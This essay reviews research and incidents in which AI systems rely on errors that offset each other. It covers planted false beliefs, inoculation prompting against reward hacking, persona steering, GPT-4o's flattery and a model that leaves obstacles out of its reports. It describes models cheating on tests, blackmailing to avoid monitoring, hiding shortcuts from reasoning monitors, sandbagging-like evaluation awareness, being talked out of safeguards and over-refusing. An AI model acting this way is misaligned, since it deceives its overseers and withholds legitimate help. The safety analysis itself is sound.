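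Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims of varying plausibility in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They compared training on documents with two methods that take less compute: using the most persuasive of 20 system prompts and editing the network's weights directly. Direct editing seldom produced a coherent belief. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of October 2025* reports that models acted on plausible claims about 25% of the time with direct editing and nearly 100% of the time with documents.

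Prompting a model to believe a false claim worked about as well as training it on documents until someone challenged the model. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against them for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while most of those trained on documents kept it and some tried to persuade Sonnet 4 of it.

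Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of disbelief inside the network using *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics about which they had planted nothing. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Could the probe tell it from a truth? |
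|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually survived | No |
| Event shortly before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Usually survived | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived | Yes |
| Absurdity | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed | Yes |

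Slocum and colleagues point out that a model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim just because a probe can pick it out. But such a claim leaves a trace that a more capable model might learn to use.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and encouraged it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, after which it only repeated itself. Once the model had settled on an answer, it rarely changed it. But 1,200 tokens is short for a current reasoning model, and a model with more time and access to other sources might do better.

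Claims about a company's security are plausible and hard to check, so they should be among the easier ones to plant, but they may be harder to maintain. A model may never encounter evidence against a false belief about golf, but a model that falsely believes somebody is watching gets such evidence whenever it breaks a rule and nobody reacts. None of these studies challenged a planted belief with that kind of evidence.

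Others doubt that such tests measure belief well. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results but argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that can be checked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may only be playing a role, or may hold a planted belief only in some contexts.

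A developer might prefer a belief that can be switched off. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents paired with a prompt line that states the relevant fact, so that the model learns to believe whatever the line contains. This works better than an ordinary prompt, but the model abandons the belief under repeated argument more easily than it would one trained into its weights.

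### Asking for the flaw during training

Training can reward unwanted behavior along with the behavior the developer wants. For example, a model may learn to pass programming tests by cheating. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* described the method in October 2025 (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

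Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model of why it works, in which training changes a language model only as far as its behaviour differs from what the training rewards. Suppose a language model normally scores 10 out of 100 for some bad trait, and the training rewards a score of 80. Without the instruction, training has to raise the score by 70 points. If the instruction alone brings the score to 70, training adds only 10. Even if all 10 points remain after the instruction is removed, the language model ends at 20 instead of 80.

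By the same reasoning, an instruction that also brings out the *good* trait will stop the model from learning it. Developers can measure both effects before training, so they can compare many wordings without training a model on each. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the flaw before training left less of it afterwards. However, when *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tried instructions that asked for bad advice, the models often behaved no worse, perhaps because their safety training made them refuse. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

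In the best-known application, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose tests could be cheated. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from one bad habit to many *emergent misalignment*. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misconduct did not follow. This was the most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried. A natural explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be a rule-breaker only when the cheating violates its instructions.

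The flaw here is a reward that reinforces cheating. What the developers tell the model only partly offsets this flaw, because the model still learns to cheat.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass by tricks such as quitting before the tests ran. They then scored the model on the average of ten measures of misconduct, including whether it used blackmail to avoid being monitored. Without inoculation, the runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation, they scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat. But researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, using their own training tasks, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

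### Where the trait comes back

An inoculated model has learned the bad trait to some extent, but shows it mainly under certain instructions. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts. They misbehaved again when the prompt was "You are evil" and, to some degree, when it merely mentioned code, as in "You write secure code". A company that sells a programming assistant might write such a prompt in good faith.

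*Conditional misalignment* (2026) measured how far the trait can return, using training data that lead a model to adopt the persona of Hitler. Without a system prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. The persona returned much more strongly, with inoculated models identifying themselves as Hitler nearly every time under that instruction, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation and given no instruction. The paper tested two instructions, which gave quite different results, and it presents its figures as illustrations.

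Developers could avoid everyday words in the instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented "quarantine" token that no user would type by chance. Misalignment rose under every prompt that contained the token. It often also rose when the prompt negated the instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms that the models had generated.

Using the instruction selectively seems to help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared plain inoculation with a "stratified" version in six training set-ups, using six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The trait leaked less with the stratified version in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 33. In the set-ups that involved harmful advice, prompts with the same structure as the training instruction still caused the most leakage.

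Inoculation is therefore safest when deployment prompts are unlike the training prompt. A developer cannot fully control this, because customers and users write many of the deployment prompts.

### Planting the permission as a belief

An inoculation prompt works only in training that the developer controls. Jose and Stastny asked whether a planted belief could give the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents explaining that cheating on tests is compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses.

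The usual tests indicated that the model had adopted the belief. It defended the belief in debate, applied it in related tasks, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. Jose and Stastny then ran the same reinforcement learning as before, without an inoculation prompt. The runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, so each of them showed more misconduct than any run without the documents.

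Some of this harm existed before the reinforcement learning began, since the documents alone made the model more willing to interfere with monitoring. But the cheating models still behaved worse when Jose and Stastny excluded the monitoring test. They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct, even though the documents denied that link.

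Creating a new association was easier than breaking an existing one. The researchers wrote 19,000 documents in which models that cheat on tests prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. A model trained on these documents and then taught to cheat gave more consequentialist reasons on moral questions. Neither step had this effect alone. An offset usually has to break an existing association, and the attempt to do that failed.

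The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and Jose and Stastny acknowledge that companies train on far more material. Other evidence also suggests caution. In a 2026 study, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the benefits of training on documents about alignment often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests. Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents only discussing Claude's tendency to cheat can increase or reduce its cheating.

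Anthropic uses synthetic documents to align Claude, along with examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, and reports that all three reduce misconduct in tests that differ from the training. The documents fit the principles Anthropic wants Claude to hold, and are an attempt to repair errors rather than offset them with other errors.

### Supplying the trait from outside

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait without words. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues described *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found each vector by comparing the model's activity when it showed the trait with its activity when it did not. In *preventative steering*, the developer adds the vector to the model's activity throughout training, then stops adding it when training ends.

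The arithmetic is similar to that of inoculation. Suppose fitting the training data requires 4 more units of sycophancy along this direction. If the developer adds 4 units with the vector during training, the weights don't need to learn any. If he adds 3, they learn 1. If he adds 6, they learn −2, and removing the vector leaves the model less sycophantic than it was before training. This example assumes that the trait is additive along one direction, but it shows why the right amount to add depends on the data.

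The alternative is to train normally and subtract the vector whenever the model runs. Chen and colleagues reported that preventative steering did less damage to the model's general ability. It also requires no steering after training. However, a vector may encode more than the trait it is named for. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) therefore varies the steering strength from 0 to 3 for sycophancy and hallucination, and checks at each strength whether the model is also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

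### Misconduct as a rational response to wrong beliefs

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that sycophancy, hallucination and deception can be rational for an agent with the wrong model of the world, and that developers should shape what an agent can believe instead of relying on rewards.

They borrow a theory from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. An agent can choose only from a limited set of world models, none of which may be right. It adopts and acts on the model that best fits its experience, and its actions then determine what it experiences next. Behaviour can persist if it produces evidence that seems to justify it.

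In their example, an assistant either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it. The assistant assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. It cannot conceive that users might like both. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = π·p(agree) + (1 − π)·(1 − p(correct)),

where p(agree) and p(correct) are the true chances of approval. It prefers to agree when θ is above one half.

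Suppose users approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreement, but the assistant assumes the two rates add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it sees 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it always corrects, it sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and keeps correcting. If users instead approve of 40% of corrections and 30% of agreement, whichever the assistant does seems worse than the alternative, so it keeps switching. Correcting is the only lasting behaviour when users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreement.

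The conclusion follows from the assumption, but Xu and colleagues do not show that real models have this limitation. Their own comparison also supports repairing the limitation, because an assistant that can estimate the two chances separately corrects users whenever correction is better rewarded, with no further condition.

The experiments tested the predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, by showing each model its last ten choices and the resulting scores. The models usually corrected the user where the theory predicted they would, varied widely where both actions scored well, and switched most where both scored badly. But a model that repeated what had just worked and changed after a failure would show much of the same pattern. The models were also instructed to maximise a user satisfaction score, so a model that agreed with users to raise its score was following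 instructions.

In the second model, an agent's pessimism makes up for its lack of any objection to exploiting a security hole. The agent can report the hole for 10 points or exploit it, which earns 100 points if the exploit goes unnoticed and loses 100 if it doesn't. Exploiting the hole has the higher expected score when the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent that cannot believe the chance is that low will always report the hole, whatever the real risk.

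In the experiment, models with an "optimistic" prompt exploited the hole nearly every time, even when they were certain to get caught. Models with a "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that beliefs rather than real risks determine safety. However, the optimistic prompt described the model as a hacker who rarely changed its estimate, even after failures. The pessimistic prompt described it as a cautious researcher and included the line "Safety is your highest priority." The prompts changed the models' values and decision rule as well as their beliefs, so the results cannot show which change mattered.

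The proof also assumes that the stakes are fixed. An agent that puts the risk of detection at 90% expects 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80 points from the exploit. If success is worth more than 1,000 points, the same agent expects more than 10 points and takes the chance. Pessimism about detection therefore protects against changes in the real risk but not against a larger reward. The server agent's fixed margin has the same weakness.

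Xu and colleagues suggested, but did not test, more robust ways than a prompt to limit beliefs, such as adding a separate risk-assessment module that cannot output a low estimate or removing the circuits that represent low risk.

### What stays in place and what later changes can break

Some of these offsets are used only during training, while others must remain for as long as the flaw they compensate for. The table covers the experiments described here.

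| Method | After training | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted belief | Stays in the weights | Did not stop misconduct from spreading |
| Belief or pessimism set by a prompt | Stays in the prompt | Not tested |
| Inoculation prompt | Removed | Not tested after removal |
| Preventative steering | Removed | Not tested after removal |
| Subtracting a persona vector | Needed whenever the model runs | Not tested |

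Removing an offset does not remove all of its risks, as the leaks from inoculated models showed. Later training might strengthen or weaken the hidden trait, and a test under ordinary prompts could miss the change.

None of these studies transferred an offset to a model's successor. A developer could reuse the documents or instructions, but would have to train the new model on them and check the effect again. A persona vector is specific to one model's internal activity, so the developer would need to find a new one. Standing instructions that compensate for a deployed model's faults also need to be checked at each upgrade. Size alone may not be an obstacle to planting beliefs, since Slocum and colleagues found that planting them worked better in larger models.

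### The objection from honesty

Falsehoods planted in a model can also mislead people. Slocum and colleagues taught a model the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong results and won unanimous approval. When asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare diseases, a model could bring up Relyvrio and its supposed success even though the question didn't mention the drug. Mixing in ordinary web text and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix during training made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

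When Wang and colleagues published their method, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that misleading models deliberately sets up an adversarial relationship with them. He argued that models already encounter lies in web text and from users, but fine-tuning is one of the few channels they might reasonably trust. He also expected the beliefs instilled this way to be brittle, and compared the models to Soviet party members who repeated propaganda on suitable occasions without really believing it.

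Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the method, replied that the concern applies mainly to widely used models, and that developers could tell those models about the practice without revealing which beliefs were false. Similarly, a virology professor might warn students that the course contains some errors meant to hinder anyone planning a weapon, and few people would feel betrayed. As for brittleness, models that knew about the technique still could not identify the planted claims.

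Kulveit answered that disclosure would teach a model to doubt even its most trusted source. He also questioned the line between research and deployment, because deployed models may suspect that they are in an experiment. Marks conceded that it is risky to promise honesty to one group while lying freely to a similar one. He wanted to keep some way for people to make believable offers to an AI, for example in return for the AI revealing its real goals.

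Later experiments partly support each of them. Planted beliefs have survived argument better than Kulveit's comparison suggests. But probes can detect most of these beliefs, and the one meant to prevent misconduct failed when training continued.

The objection has less force against inoculation prompting. A developer who tells a model that it may cheat in a particular exercise is giving permission, and can do so sincerely. Claude's published constitution mentions the practice, as Jose and Stastny note. A developer who wants a model to expect monitoring can likewise make the claim true by monitoring the model. The developer then doesn't need to distort the model's beliefs, and the deterrent still works if the model checks them.

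## Case reports and system tests in which one component changed

Many AI systems are chains of models, each using the output of the one before, and different teams often train and replace the models separately. Researchers have improved one part of such a chain and measured the effect on the whole system. Companies have also published accounts of products that went wrong after a change. The researchers' tests give better evidence of cause and effect, but the companies' accounts concern systems that many people relied on.

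### Better parts, worse systems

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) define a *self-defeating improvement* as replacing a model with one that does better on its own test but makes a later model in the chain do worse, even after engineers retrain the later model. The invoice program described earlier would not count, because it rejected good invoices due to an outdated threshold, and choosing a new threshold would have fixed the problem.

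This can happen when two models make opposite errors. Suppose a heating controller reads two thermometers. Each is typically off by 4 degrees, but whenever one reads too high, the other reads too low by the same amount, so their average is always exact. An engineer replaces one with a thermometer that is typically off by only 1 degree, with errors unrelated to the other's. The controller can no longer calculate the exact temperature. Even if someone retunes it to give the new thermometer nearly all the weight, it will typically be off by about 0.97 degrees (assuming the errors follow a bell curve).

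Wu and colleagues give an example with two classifiers that make opposite errors. A third model receives only their yes-or-no outputs and learns to classify every case correctly from the pattern of disagreement. When a better classifier replaces one of the two, the pattern disappears and the third model starts making mistakes. The best version of one classifier therefore depends on which version of the other is in use.

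They also looked for self-defeating improvements in a more realistic system, which uses two side-by-side cameras to find cars and pedestrians, as a self-driving car might. A depth model estimates the *disparity* of each point, which is how far it shifts between the left and right pictures. Nearer objects shift more, so disparity gives distance. Other models then search the resulting three-dimensional map for cars and pedestrians.

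Wu and colleagues trained one depth model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second was better by average disparity error, at 1.21 against 1.28 for the first. They then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, with each depth model. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100.

| Detector | First depth model | Improved depth model |
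|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on near ones | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on near ones | 44.1 | 46.1 |

Both car detectors did slightly worse with the improved depth model. Most cars are fairly far away, where the improved model was less accurate than the original. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres of the cameras, but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that.

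The result for pedestrians is more surprising. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved depth model was more accurate, yet one detector still lost almost 7 points. Its training examples included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and Wu and colleagues think this made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the improved depth model helped both detectors.

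These two changes also offset each other in Point-RCNN. When made separately, improving the depth model lowered its score by 7 points and leaving out distant pedestrians lowered it by 4. Making both changes left the score about the same, but an engineer who tried them one at a time would have rejected both.

The stereo system shows that a component can improve on its own test and still make the whole system worse. This happened because the depth model's test measured something other than what the detectors needed, not because the change removed one of two errors that had been cancelling each other.

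### Repairing a system by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to test a repair before building it. The researchers studied a system that captions pictures in three stages. A detector lists words for what it finds in the picture. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns the list into 500 possible captions, and a reranker chooses the one that fits best. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one stage, passed the corrected output to the next, and had people judge the final captions for 1,000 pictures.

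| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions | Quality of language (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.51 |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | 4.51 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | 4.43 |
| Detector, both | 68.0% | 4.43 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 4.63 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 4.63 |
| All three stages | 86.9% | 4.66 |

Most corrections helped, but correcting the activities alone lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 percentage points. Correcting both activities and objects lowered it by 1.1 points compared with correcting objects alone. These drops amount to only 7 and 11 captions and could be chance. But the captions also became less well written. Nushi and colleagues found that the language model often failed to fit the right verb into a sensible sentence, and produced phrases like "A woman holding an office". With all three stages corrected, the language was better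 than it had been at the start. This fits the theory of second best, since accurate verbs did harm only while the later stages were flawed.

One picture shows a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector had wrongly listed a computer, but when people removed that word, the caption got worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, so it described a person instead. The false word had accidentally kept the caption closer to the truth.

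Nushi and colleagues warn that designers sometimes tune a later component to suppress the errors of an earlier one, and that repairing the earlier one may then cause new failures. They recommend testing repairs both singly and together. All the corrections, made by hand, cost $1,850, which is little compared with rebuilding a component for no benefit. The system's designers were surprised that the reranker, not the detector, was the most useful part to improve. A real repair would be less thorough than correction by hand, so its effect could differ.

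### Corrections built on corrections

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes a "correction cascade". A team needs to solve a problem slightly different from one an existing model solves, so it trains a small model to correct that model's output. Another team then builds a second correction on top of the first.

Suppose a retailer's model forecasts 80 sales a day for a typical shop that makes 100. The staffing team cannot change the model, so it adds 20 to the forecast. A regional team, whose shops each make 10 fewer sales a day than a typical shop, takes the staffing team's figure and subtracts 10. If someone then fixes the original model so that it correctly forecasts 100, the staffing team's figure rises to 120 and the regional team's to 110, when the right answers are 100 and 90. Both teams will want the old forecast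 back. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, in which making any one component more accurate makes the system worse.

Such a correction can also arise without anyone deciding on it. A model trained on a miscalibrated input will learn to compensate for the miscalibration, and will make errors when the team responsible for the input fixes it without notice. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of an input until the models that use it are ready for the change. For cascades, they suggest training the original model to handle the new cases itself, or accepting the expense of a separate model. Their paper draws on experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Wu and colleagues quote its phrase "changing anything changes everything", which is a warning to engineers and isn't literally true.

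### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of a change to one component exposing a hidden fault is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that used no AI. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited made the machine, which gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs the events.

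The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed part of the correction, and the machine fired the stronger beam without the target in place.

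The earlier Therac-20 had the same software fault, but it also had separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings did not match. The manufacturer decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the fault in the Therac-20 used there for teaching. Students who typed odd sequences of commands had been blowing its fuses, but nobody was hurt.

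The hardware interlocks were more a safeguard than an offsetting error, because they did not distort anything to cancel the software fault. But they hid the fault as an offsetting error would, and for years people credited the software with apparently safe treatment that was due to the hardware. An early safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded software faults.

The causal explanation of the Tyler accidents is about as well supported as a case report allows, because the same fault blew fuses on one machine and caused overdoses on the other. But a later overdose in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software fault, and Leveson and Turner also blame poor engineering practice, obscure error messages and the manufacturer's slowness to believe the first complaints.

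### GPT-4o and flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, describes several changes made at once, including an extra reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

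The original flaw was that some of the training reward favoured agreement, and users' ratings added to it because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. A restraint on flattery can fail without being removed if it counts for less of the total reward. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 2 points less than an honest one under the primary signal and 3 points more under users' ratings. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point less overall. If they count for half, it scores half a point more.

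OpenAI did not report that anyone had designed the primary signal to restrain flattery. If nobody had, the offset was accidental, and the people who added the new signals had no reason to protect it. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The combined update did well in the company's standard tests and among the users who tried it first, although some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off.

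The return to the old version is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it reversed every change at once, so it cannot show which one was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one signal at a time. Before fully withdrawing the update, OpenAI also changed the system prompt to curb the flattery, so for about a day the model's instructions provided an offset in place of the one lost in training.

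### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people. It suspended the feature about three weeks later, after users who asked for pictures of German soldiers in the Second World War or the founders of the United States got pictures of people of many ethnicities. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

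Earlier image generators had the flaw that the tuning was meant to correct. Their training pictures overrepresented some kinds of people, so a request for a doctor might nearly always produce a white man. Suppose a model does this 90% of the time, and its designers add a correction that lowers the figure to 50%. If the same correction applies to requests for a German soldier of 1943, it will introduce errors into pictures that were accurate, because the model's narrow range of outputs matches the facts in that case.

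In this case, the users' requests changed, or at least included a kind that the designers had not provided for, while the system's components stayed the same. This was therefore a distribution shift. The offset was meant to compensate for an error that varied from one request to the next, but the offset did not vary with the error.

In Google's account, Raghavan confirmed both the tuning and the missing exception. The original flaw was probably skewed training data, but that is an inference, because Raghavan gave the wishes of users around the world as the reason for the tuning. He also described a second problem that tuning for variety would not explain: the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

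### Prompts that outlast their models

Many of the instructions developers write for a language model compensate for habits of the model they were using at the time. *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Earlier models used tools too rarely, so developers wrote lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". The newer models respond more strongly to instructions, so the same wording may make them use the tool when they should not. Anthropic recommends toning down the wording.

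OpenAI's users have had similar trouble with GPT-6 Astra. Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* reviews the kinds of instructions people had accumulated while using older models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Instruction | What it compensated for | Effect on the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests and check your work | Older models needed encouragement to do so | Needless testing |
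| Always ask first, in strong language | An older model had acted without permission | Stops where the user would be happy for it to go on |
| Detailed step-by-step recipes | Older models coped badly with ambiguity | Worse results than looser guidance |

In these cases, the model's default behavior may have changed, or its response to emphatic wording may have, and the two changes call for different remedies. Suppose an older model should search the web on 70% of questions but searches on only 50%, and emphatic wording raises the rate to 70%. If the next model searches on 70% without that wording, the developer should delete it. If the next model still searches on only 50% by default but the same wording now raises the rate to 90%, the developer should keep the instruction but soften it. Anthropic's explanation is mostly about a changed response to wording, while Provencher's remark about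 testing is about changed default behavior.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends auditing the instruction files a model can read, and suggests asking the model to quote the exact instruction that made it stop whenever it stops early. The guide also supplies new compensating prompts. GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more readily than earlier models, so one prompt calls for a "bias towards action" and another tells it not to add unsolicited warnings. It also tests very thoroughly, so a third prompt tells it not to write tests for small, reversible changes. The advice on testing has thus changed direction within a few generations of model.

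These new prompts could also overcorrect, with worse consequences. An instruction to press on could make a bolder successor reckless if it is left in place, whereas a leftover instruction to ask first makes an agent slow. OpenAI's wording does make an exception for actions that are clearly destructive or irreversible.

A single set of instructions may also not suit every model that uses it. Provencher points out that several people's agents may read the same file while running different models, and that guidance that helps a smaller model may hold back GPT-6 Astra.

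This advice comes from people who see many users' problems, but they don't publish measurements with it. It is more credible because two competing companies say much the same. The problem also seems to recur, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists prompts designed for earlier models among the topics of its guide to Claude Fable 5.2.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's missing obstacles

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to the company's safety findings as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For example, it might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

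A developer could offset this flaw with a standing instruction to report every obstacle that affected the work. The instruction wouldn't change the model, so a business that ran GPT-6.2 Astra without it would probably see the original rate of omissions. The instruction would have to stay in place as long as the flaw lasts, unlike an inoculation prompt, which developers remove after training.

Yet an instruction to report obstacles would carry less risk than most offsets, because reporting them is right in itself. If the next model reports obstacles without prompting, the instruction will be redundant but should do little harm. If the developer instead exaggerates, telling the model to mention every conceivable difficulty so that it reports the important ones, a more candid model would overwhelm its users with trivia. Developers should therefore try stating exactly what they want before adding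 emphasis such as capital letters.

The instruction's effect would also be easier to check than the cause of GPT-4o's flattery, since anyone with access can run the same model on the same tasks with and without the instruction. OpenAI also changed GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol themselves, and that change will need more attention later. Mowshowitz reports that the company moved the boundaries of what the models refuse after finding them easier to talk out of their safeguards. If a later model resists such attempts better, keeping the same boundaries may make it refuse legitimate requests for no benefit.

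### Penalties that only hide an error

A correction can look like an offset merely because of what the developer counts. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 40 of 100 tasks and mentions them in its written reasoning on 30 of those 40. Its developer starts to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. The model then takes 10 shortcuts that it mentions and 28 that it doesn't. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by two thirds, but the total has fallen only from 40 to 38.

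This penalty is not an offset, because it hardly pushes the model towards doing the work properly. It mostly teaches the model to keep quiet about its shortcuts, which moves the error to where the developer is not looking. Removing an offset makes the agent's conduct worse, whereas removing this penalty would probably leave the model taking the same shortcuts in the open, where they would be easier to catch.

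A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model took openly would conclude that the penalty had worked. The developer would have to compare what the model wrote with what it did to find the hidden ones.

### How far published failures mislead

Published accounts of failures overstate how often compensating errors stop cancelling out. A company has to explain itself when its product flatters millions of people or generates historically inaccurate images of soldiers, but companies rarely report it when an old correction still works after an upgrade.

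Selective publication can make failures look much more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 offsets go through an upgrade and 5% of them break. If companies publish accounts of half the failures and one in 100 uneventful upgrades, the published cases will include 25 failures and about 10 successes. Roughly 70% of the published cases will be failures, although the true failure rate is 5%.

Tests are less prone to this if researchers report everything they tried. Nushi and colleagues tested ten sets of corrections on the captioning system, and nine increased the share of satisfactory captions. This suggests that most repairs are worth making, though it is only one system, and a correction can help on average while making some captions worse. Wu and colleagues, who set out to show that self-defeating improvements exist, also note that a better upstream model often improves the models that depend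 on it.

The published cases may still miss many failures, because the failures that become public are those that users could see. An agent that has become slightly too cautious, or a longer queue at a clerk's desk, will seldom lead to an investigation. The published cases therefore probably understate how many offsets fail, even though they exaggerate the proportion that do.

### Checks at each update

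In several of these cases, the people who changed the system did not know what its good behaviour depended on. The first check is therefore to write down the reason for each offset when adding it. A useful entry includes the flaw, the test that measures it, the model and kinds of case the offset was tuned for, and what would justify removing it. For example, if GPT-6.2 Astra leaves obstacles out of its reports and a developer adds an instruction to include them, the entry might list that flaw, the omission rate with and without the instruction, and how low the rate without it must fall before the developer can delete the instruction.

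The second check, at every update, is to run the system without the offset. If the new version does worse without it, the flaw is still there, and the developer should check whether the offset's strength is still right. If it does better, the offset is no longer needed. If there is no difference, the offset may be redundant, or the test may lack the cases the offset was meant for.

The test has to measure the particular flaw. OpenAI would have learned little about flattery by removing one of GPT-4o's reward signals as long as no release test measured flattery. The test should also include cases where the compensation should have no effect, such as requests for historical scenes when the system is an image generator that aims for variety.

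Tests that remove one offset at a time can miss offsets that duplicate each other. Suppose either of two instructions is enough to stop an agent from deleting files. Removing just one changes nothing, so both look redundant, and a developer who trusts those results will remove both. Testing each removal separately and then all of them together would catch this. For ten offsets, that takes 11 extra runs, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

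Some offsets are hard to remove for a test. Developers can delete a line from a prompt in seconds, but to find out what a reward signal contributes, they must train a model without it, perhaps a smaller one. Testers should not switch off an interlock on a machine that is treating patients, but they can count how often it acts instead. Every fuse that blew on the Therac-20 was evidence of a fault in the software, and a manufacturer that had collected and explained those incidents would have had reason to keep the protective circuits.

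A capable model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test with the offset removed may not continue in deployment. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. A developer could first remove the offset from a small share of ordinary, low-stakes tasks and compare the agent's reports with the logs of what it did.
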